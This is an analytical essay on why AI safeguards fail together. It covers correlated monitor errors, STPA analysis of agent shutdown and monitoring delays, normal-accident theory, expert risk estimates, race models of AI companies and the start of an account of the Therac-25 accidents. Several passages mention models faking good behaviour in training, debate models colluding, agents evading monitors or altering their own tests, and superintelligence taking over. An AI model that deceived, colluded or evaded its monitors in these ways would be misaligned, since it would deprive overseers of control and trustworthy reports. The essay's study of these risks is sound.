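Companies increasingly use AI models to check other AI models, so it matters how often two models miss the same thing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested 15 openly available models on true and false statements, such as a claim that 61 is larger than 72, and counted how often both models in a pair accepted a false one. In their written answers, both models accepted 13.3% of the false statements. The rate fell to 9.1% when the researchers used probes, which are small classifiers trained to tell true from false using a model's internal activity. It fell because the probes were more accurate, though their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

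A company might try to avoid shared errors by choosing a monitor from a different developer. In one version of the experiment, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly. The benefit is small because, under the formula, cutting the correlation by 0.1 at a 10% error rate reduces shared errors by only 0.9 percentage points, and a slightly less accurate partner model can cancel that out. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a study in which a panel of nine frontier models carried about as much independent information as two.

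Their models judged fixed statements, which is much simpler than watching an agent work for hours. They suggest that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more correlation among accurate models and among those from the same developer. This is a concern for a company that uses its best model to monitor other copies of that model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the same kind of AI model writes a program, defends it and tests it. If the model tends to miss some type of flaw, the flaw can pass through all three stages.

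Redundancy can still help when failures are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents instead of human programmers. The agents wrote the same missile-defence program in three programming languages. The researchers kept the 48 versions that passed a short screening test and ran each one on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

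They then took every group of three versions and used the majority's answer. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three on 131. If the failures had been independent, three versions with that average failure rate would have produced a wrong majority less than once in the million inputs. Voting therefore removed about two-thirds of the failures, which is worthwhile but far less than the several-hundredfold reduction the simple formula predicts. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Clarifying those parts would have helped all the versions, which is why skipping early work on a specification can do more harm than skipping a later check.

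The methods for training models to behave well may also share weaknesses. Dung and Mai considered seven such methods and seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into current practice: training on people's ratings of answers, training on an AI model's ratings, and using a weaker system's judgments to train a stronger one. Five of the seven conditions could make all three fail. For example, all three might fail to correct a model that learned early in training to fake good behaviour. A company that used all three would then have much less protection than it would get from three methods that failed independently.

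By contrast, Dung and Mai found that two other methods had mostly different weaknesses. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but fails if the two collude. Representation engineering directly changes a model's internal activity, so collusion is irrelevant, but a model that became deceptive early enough might fool it. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It is based on their judgments about how each method would fail rather than on measured failures, and it leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations.

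### Accidents without a broken part

These formulas treat a safeguard as something that either works or fails. But accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999, probably because its software mistook a brief signal from the unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software both worked as specified, but nobody had designed them to handle that signal together.

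System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding such problems in advance. It comes from Leveson's work, which treats accidents as failures of control. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to frontier AI. The analysis has four stages:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to them.
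2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back.
3. For each command, work out how it could be unsafe.
4. Find the chains of events that could lead to each unsafe command.

The command to shut down an agent can be unsafe in several ways. An engineer might fail to give it when it is needed, or give it when stopping does harm, such as halfway through moving a database. The command might also come too late, or end too soon because the engineer stops one copy of the agent and leaves others running. In the fourth stage, the analyst asks why a command might be late. The monitor's alert might wait in a queue, or the engineer on duty might need permission from a manager who is asleep. No component has failed in either case, so a list of component failures would leave out both.

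Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to their generic AI company, which uses a coding agent on its own software. One method checks whether a plan makes someone responsible for every control. The published plans gave no named owner for several important tasks:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI system's work
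- reporting incidents

The record had much more detail on sandboxes, approved commands and similar controls, but it did not specify who writes the rules they enforce. A named officer could expand deployment by allowing temporary use of a model before an audit, but no named officer had the authority to restrict deployment.

The System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) found that shutdown commands can arrive too late. An agent that ran one command every ten seconds would complete 180 commands during the half-hour monitoring delay. Because the monitor reviews a session after it ends, its warning may also reach the code reviewers after they have merged the agent's work. Adding another monitor with the same delay would not help.

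The third method is to look for ordinary variations that can add up to a hazard. At the generic company, the same policies shape the agent's permissions, the code reviews and the monitoring. Under pressure to work faster, staff might grant more exceptions to the sandbox rules and delete alerts that never seem to catch anything, while the same number of reviewers have more and more code to check. Each change may be reasonable on its own, but together they weaken every safeguard, which amounts to a slow rise in c in the layered model. Replacing the AI model can have a similar effect immediately, because the monitor may still be set up for the old one.

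Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so some of the gaps they found may not exist in practice. A company may have assigned a task internally even if its published framework does not say who is responsible for it. Other analysts might also have drawn the control structure differently. The findings therefore identify places where neglect could occur, but they do not estimate how often it does or how much risk it adds.

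These methods also have trouble with deliberate evasion. The analysis of ordinary variation assumes that people and systems are doing their best, which would not be true of an agent trying to evade its monitor. Barrett and colleagues, who used STPA to list possible causes of loss of control, say their framework does not address alignment and its use for superintelligence is an open question.

### Normal accidents

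Both the layered model and STPA imply that careful work can reduce the risk. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems are both complex, so small failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one problem quickly causes the next and leaves little time to step in. He called serious accidents in such systems "normal" because they come from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

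Adding safeguards may not solve this, because every safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. In 1966 a reactor near Detroit suffered a partial meltdown after a piece of metal came loose from a safety device and blocked the flow of coolant. The designers had added the device late in the project. A monitor that can pause an AI agent could similarly cause trouble if it stopped the agent halfway through a repair.

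Perrow also thought that such systems place conflicting demands on an organisation. They need strict central procedures because tight coupling leaves no time to improvise, but they also need operators to use their own judgment because the systems are too complex for procedures to cover every case.

In the late 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to manage both. They observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and a nuclear plant, and called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, officers normally gave the orders, but during busy flight operations decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even the lowest-ranking sailor could stop a landing. On one carrier, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. Officers diverted planes to bases on land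 until someone found the tool, and publicly commended the sailor the next day.

This research shows that central procedures and local judgment can coexist. It is weaker evidence that such practices prevent accidents, because the researchers chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones with bad records. The organisations had also spent decades learning to use fairly stable technology, while AI companies replace their models every few months.

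The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off the sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

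In 2009, Leveson and three colleagues objected to Perrow's theory for a different reason, arguing that engineers choose how complex and tightly coupled a system will be. Adding backups is often not the best way to make it safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard altogether, simplify the design or give people more time to react. For example, an agent without internet access needs no monitor for its internet traffic. In the same article, Leveson and her colleagues criticised the Berkeley research for treating reliability as safety, since a system can reliably do something dangerous.

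Leveson's objection is convincing, at least against the idea that care is futile. Perrow's theory is a good reason not to add layers indiscriminately, and it makes zero risk an unrealistic goal, but care can still make accidents less frequent. Commercial flying, for instance, is many times safer than it was in 1984, even though aircraft are more complex. Perrow later wrote that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* were not normal accidents, and blamed leaders who had not tried very hard to prevent them.

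### Alignment may be too hard

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have a separate reason to doubt that care would help. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that companies train a model until it behaves as they want, without designing its aims, and that many different aims could produce the same behaviour in training. They conclude that a superintelligence would probably end up with aims nobody intended. It would have reason to take resources and resist interference, and people would be unable to stop it.

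Engineers usually improve a technology by studying its failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious failure of a superintelligence to leave no chance to learn from it and try again. They compare the problem to launching a space probe that nobody can reach for repairs. Methods that worked on weaker models would have to work on the first model capable of taking over, without a realistic test beforehand.

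In the layered model, this means p is close to 1. If each safeguard fails 99% of the time against a superintelligence, the probability that all of them fail is 97% with three safeguards and 96% with four, so leaving one out makes almost no difference.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) quotes Soares applying this view to Plan A, a careful scenario by the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, share research and delay superintelligence until about 2040. Soares praised it as the best concrete vision of a positive future but doubted that it would work, because people working on alignment with the help of AI would probably converge on wrong answers. Soares still saw some value in trying, since a slower, more open process might produce evidence that convinced world leaders to shut down the development of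 superintelligence.

Even on this view, safety work could matter by changing whether anyone builds the system. In other industries, too, a hazard analysis can show that nobody should build the plant. A company that skipped the analysis or ignored its result would be neglecting the one precaution that Soares thinks might work.

Researchers disagree mainly about whether lessons from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. Those who expect them to carry over hope to find misalignment while they can still correct it, and then use trusted models to help study the next generation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model capable of taking over differs from its predecessors in exactly the way that matters. Their argument gives little reason to think that a sandbox or a working shutdown procedure is useless for today's agents. Experiments show that safety training can change how current models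 behave, but they can't settle whether those lessons will apply to stronger models.

### AI may be a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less worried. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. A new model can appear suddenly, but hospitals, banks and factories need time to learn what it does well and reorganise their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this delay to give people time to notice problems and respond.

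They also think people can control AI systems without solving alignment. They recommend familiar engineering measures, such as giving a system only the access it needs, monitoring it, keeping audit records and building in fail-safes that limit damage. They expect companies to have commercial reasons to use many of these measures, because customers avoid unreliable products. They point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records have done badly.

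Ordinary controls are a form of safety engineering, though if they suffice, special precautions against loss of control may add little. Suppose ordinary controls reduce the yearly chance of losing control from 5% to 0.1%. Someone who believes this can reasonably be calm about a company that uses them, but should expect the risk to be 50 times higher at a company that does not. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is therefore compatible with the claim that neglect raises the risk, and arguably depends on it. They are optimistic partly because they expect companies to do this work, and whether companies do it depends on incentives as well as engineering.

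Slow adoption is also less reassuring inside AI companies. A bank may take years to trust an agent with its main systems, but an AI company can give a new agent access to its own code before customers have seen it. Carlucci and colleagues chose this setting because an agent there may be able to change the tests and monitoring meant to keep it under control.

### What experts estimate

Experts disagree widely about the probability of disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), insiders call their estimate "p(doom)", which some use to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Axios also notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put them at about 99%.

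Surveys give much lower figures. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked thousands of AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the median answer was 5% for most versions of the question and 10% for the version about people's inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it should not be more likely than all the causes combined. Different people answered some of the versions, but the higher figure for the narrower question still suggests that wording affects these estimates a lot.

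Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because many of the questions seemed to assume that AI was an existential threat. If other sceptics did the same, the results would lean towards the views of people who are more worried.

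More recent estimates come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public in May and June 2026. It asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities for two speeds of AI progress:

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
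|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert also gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. None of these figures is a probability of loss of control. People could use AI to kill millions while keeping full control of it, or lose control of it without mass deaths.

The estimates depend on the speed of AI progress, not the amount of safety work. The two are related, since forecasters said rapid progress is riskier partly because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But rapid progress also produces more capable AI, so the fivefold difference by 2050 cannot be attributed to missing safety work.

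In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates how the probability of an AI takeover, a severe form of loss of control, depends on safety effort. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and came second among 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest. Greenblatt puts the risk at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. Three plans fall between these extremes: the US government secures one to three years for safety work, the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months, or a small team inside a company works with limited computing power.

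This is one well-informed person's judgment, and the plans it compares differ in several ways. The safest plan includes more safety work, but also slower AI development and cooperation between governments, either of which could reduce the risk on its own. To isolate the effect of neglect, forecasters would have to compare two companies that build the same model at the same speed, only one of which skips a particular safety step.

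## Why competitors cut safety work, according to economic models

Whether a company does its safety work depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Economists study such situations with game theory, which works out each player's best choice given the others' choices. A simple made-up game shows how two companies can make a disaster more likely even though neither wants one.

### A game with two companies

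Two companies are racing to release a powerful AI system, and the winner gets a prize worth 1. Each can test its system fully or cut testing to save time. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one cuts testing, it wins 80% of the time. The winner's system causes a disaster, which destroys the prize, 2% of the time if it was fully tested and 20% of the time if testing was cut.

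A company's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the chance that no disaster follows. If both companies test, for example, each has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49.

| | Rival tests | Rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | 0.49 | 0.196 |
| **Company cuts testing** | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Each company does better if it cuts testing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut testing and get 0.40 each, when they could have got 0.49 each if both had tested. The chance of disaster rises from 2% to 20%, even though both companies know the risks. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a label that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the leading AI companies.

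So far, the only loss from a disaster has been the prize. Suppose each company also loses an amount D, whichever one caused the disaster. If both test, each gets 0.49 − 0.02D. If one of them then cuts testing, the chance of disaster rises to 16.4% (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2%), and that company gets 0.64 − 0.164D. Cutting testing stops being worthwhile once D exceeds about 1.04 times the value of the prize.

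If both companies cut testing, the loss D must be much larger before either gains by switching. Each gets 0.40 − 0.20D when both cut, and a company that switches to testing gets 0.196 − 0.164D, so switching is better for it only if D is above about 5.7.

If D is between 1.04 and 5.7, it is stable for both companies to test or for both to skip testing, because neither gains by changing its choice alone. Which outcome results depends on whether each company trusts the other to test. If D is 2, a company should test if it thinks its rival is at least 49% likely to test. If D is 3, 25% is enough. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, rejects the usual "prisoner's dilemma" label and lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger. In this game, too, the label is right only if D is small, below 1.04.

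The second threshold is high because a company that tests alone will probably lose to its rival, so its testing lowers the chance of disaster only from 20% to 16.4%. If the careless rival were certain to win, testing alone would not lower the risk at all, and no value of D would make it worthwhile. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. In its model, companies race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is".

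### More rivals, more hostility, more knowledge

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, extended the problem to any number of teams and any level of safety. Their model has four main variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ.
- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
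- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s, its skill minus its level of precaution, wins the race. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When skill mostly decides the race (a large µ), a team gains little by cutting precautions.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all of them choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

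se/µ = 1/n

s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, they produce these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
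|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. To the researchers' surprise, the risk also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut precautions, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. However, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams cut precautions and they are then less likely to win.

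The results depend heavily on e, which measures how bad a company considers losing the race compared with a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives every company a payoff of 0 after a disaster, and so assumes that disaster hurts them all equally. An executive who thinks the disaster could be human extinction should regard losing a market as trivial by comparison, which puts e close to 0 and makes complete safety the best choice. The model predicts a dangerous race only if companies hate losing nearly as much as they fear disaster, or if skill has little effect on who wins.

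Armstrong and colleagues also assume that skimping on precautions makes disaster more likely. Other race models make similar assumptions, so none of these models is evidence that neglect is dangerous.

### Speed as well as testing

Recent models focus more on the speed of development, which affects how much safety work anyone has time to do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

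Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attaches numbers to a similar race. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that beats top human experts in every domain. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so slower companies reach each level of capability better prepared. Gan takes as given that three racing companies would put half their computing power into research, cross this period in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control. The other results follow from those assumptions:

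| Situation | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three under a common rule, delay of 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three under a common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

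The common rule maximises the companies' joint payoff and ignores everyone else's losses, yet it is still far slower than the race. A racing company goes faster because it considers only its own stake, a third of what the industry would lose, and because speed improves its chance of beating its rivals. Without the contest for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. If the contest remained but each company counted all the danger that its own research added, the chance would be 33%.

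These percentages illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that three companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The race is still much more dangerous than coordination, but the difference in risk shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

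In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The companies respond by racing faster, increasing research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. This offsets some of the benefit of the added safety work, but the risk still falls.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if every company published all its research immediately, because none could then get ahead. Real open-source releases fall well short of this because they come late and leave some research private. They also help foreign rivals.

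### Whether rivals can hold back without a rule

In Gan's model, a voluntary promise to slow down would not last, because each company would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. In their model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each sees what the other does. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where the companies' top speed is 1. Disaster becomes possible when the leading company gets ahead of safety research.

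Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it, and h the effective rate of disaster in a race. There are three cases:

- If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and keeping pace with safety research cannot last.
- If h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint can both last.
- If h is above (1 − g)α, restraint can last and an unconditional race cannot.

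With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both limits, so it reduces the danger directly and also makes restraint easier to sustain.

The middle case resembles the two-company game with D between 1.04 and 5.7. The last case is much more optimistic than *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because in it a large enough danger deters an all-out race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader's capability creates danger, so a leader that holds back removes the risk at least until its rival catches up. Companies have much less reason to hold back if the danger would continue without them.

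Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh show that the longer a company's internal models stay hidden from rivals, the bigger the lead it can build by cheating. In the middle case, restraint lasts only if rivals can see the models soon enough.

Companies may also keep racing because they don't trust each other to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can stop for good but cannot be sure that their rival is rational enough ever to stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. If trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or race to disaster. If trust is high, an endless race between two rational companies becomes very unlikely. Somewhat better monitoring can backfire at intermediate levels of trust, because each company is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Fast monitoring removes this problem.

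This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. But in their model, teams choose a level of safety once and cannot react to each other. If companies can react, seeing a rival slow down gives them a reason to slow down too. An inspector who can verify what companies are doing would therefore help more than a public ranking of who is ahead.

A few researchers have watched people play such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), AI models played a game of this type and followed more extreme strategies than people did. A safe move advanced a company by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe moves added to the company's risk of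 losing everything at the end. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Unsafe moves endangered only the company that made them, so the game leaves out the shared disaster that makes loss of control different.

### When competition protects safety work

The two-company game makes carelessness profitable by assumption. Changing the payoffs can make care profitable instead.

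Liability is one way to do this. Suppose a company that causes a disaster must pay F, while its rival pays nothing. The outcome where both companies test becomes stable once F exceeds 1, and the outcome where both cut testing stops being stable once F exceeds about 2.1. The comparable threshold for the shared loss D was 5.7. Liability works better because a company that tests alone avoids most of the cost, even if its rival causes a disaster.

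David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, wants product liability rather than a system of government approvals to discipline AI companies, Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Strict European liability rules start on 9 December 2026.

Liability is a better remedy for harms such as deleted databases than for the worst outcomes. It requires someone to trace the harm to its source, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A company also cannot pay more than it owns. If its assets are worth about as much as the prize, F cannot go much above 1, so it remains a stable outcome for both companies to cut safety work. And after a permanent loss of control, there might be no court to collect the money.

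Customers can also encourage testing by avoiding untested products. In the original game, a company that cuts testing when its rival does not wins 80% of the time. If enough customers avoid untested products to bring this below about 59%, testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this, but it requires that customers can tell which company tested. They will notice an agent that deletes their files, but not one that evades a monitor inside the company that built it.

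Reputation works similarly if the public blames the company responsible. If an accident discredits the whole industry, careful companies lose too, and reputation acts more like D than F.

These pressures may all be too weak to stop companies from cutting safety work when they want to release a product first. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Statistical studies of other industries are a better test of whether firms under financial pressure cut safety work.

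### What the companies say

Executives describe a position much like the one in the models. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from January 2026 about whether to support a pause if every competitor paused too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

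In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company that knew its rivals would stop should keep going and take the prize. Hassabis's answer, if sincere, fits the version of the game in which the outcome depends on trust. But the answer is weak evidence of what DeepMind would do, because it is easy to say this about a pause that nobody expects.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei was among them. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if it ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They acknowledged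 "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, which is the problem in the two-company game.

On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial "race to the bottom" could worsen the risks of AI, including loss of control, and that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Hassabis said they agreed the same day.

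On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord could lower the risk by improving safety work but would not slow the race, because each company still gains just as much by going faster.

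Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed binding law in November. Frontier companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside them. The government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. In the economic models, these rules would make it harder for every company to cut safety work, so a careful company would lose less. The waiting period is much milder than Gan's common rule, though the waits would add up over several AI models.

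The statements show that executives recognise the problem, but not how strongly competition affects their decisions. A company can also blame its rivals for choices it would have made anyway. Records of what companies did, including changes to their safety commitments, are better evidence.

### Objections to the calls for a slowdown

According to the summary in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks replied to the September calls that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down. Gan's model partly supports both sides. If one of three companies nearly stops its research, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is only 27% of what a common rule would achieve, so the companies have a good reason to want one. But it is still large, and a company that believes its own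 warnings could bring it about by acting alone.

Sacks also called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, for example through rules that large companies can afford and newcomers can't. Some people who want regulation share this concern. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but would not leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. These are reasons to have someone other than these companies write the rules, but they do not refute the claim that competition weakens safety work, which Karpf accepts.

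Another objection is that slowing only the careful companies lets careless ones take the lead. Amodei makes a related point about countries in a September essay, warning that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. In the two-company game, the objection holds when only one company tests. The chance of disaster is then 16.4%, but if the careful company drops out, the careless one is certain to win and the chance rises to 20%.

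But the chance is also 20% if the careful company stays in the race and cuts its testing to keep up. The argument can justify staying in the race but not skipping safety work, because the company's presence helps only while it is more careful than its rival. Every company can also tell itself that it is the careful one. And a company that races may push others to race harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this effect, together with the dangers of haste, makes racing a bad choice even for a company or country that cares only about itself.

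Gan's model, in which one company's restraint lowers the risk, assumes all the companies are equally careful. The objection to one company holding back alone is stronger if its rivals are much more reckless and would not slow down in response. A rule that applies to every company avoids this problem, but it has to reach the careless ones, including those in other countries.

### Antitrust

In these models, competitors cut less safety work when there are fewer of them or when they make agreements with each other, but both conditions can raise antitrust concerns. Armstrong and colleagues, for instance, recommend encouraging teams to merge. Rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly may deprive customers of better ones.

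On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the executives' statements of 12 September amounted to an illegal deal to slow development that would reduce the value of subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs also cite the July letter as a sign that the coordination had begun months earlier.

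The plaintiffs say the companies are not allowed to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer argues that private agreements between powerful companies would themselves cause people to lose control of AI. In the game, though, individual accountability protects safety only if each company pays enough for the harm it causes. If much of the harm falls on others, two companies acting separately can both choose to cut testing.

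The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also accept companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, "or at least enable" them. Gan points out that the Justice Department already judges some joint research and standard-setting under a rule of reason, which weighs the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition. Gan suggests treating safety standards and limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but warns that even this narrow exemption could do harm.

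## What accident investigations found about skipped steps and ignored warnings

The economic models assume that cutting precautions makes a disaster more likely. Accident investigators can examine this in individual cases, using the wreckage, internal memos and testimony from the people involved to work out what happened and what would have prevented it.

### The Therac-25 radiation machine

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died of complications. A single treatment is usually about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but several of these patients received more than 10,000. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*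 (1993), from lawsuits, regulators' files and letters.

The manufacturer was Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Its earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, circuits and mechanical locks that keep the beam off if the machine is not set up safely. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software that one programmer had adapted from older machines.

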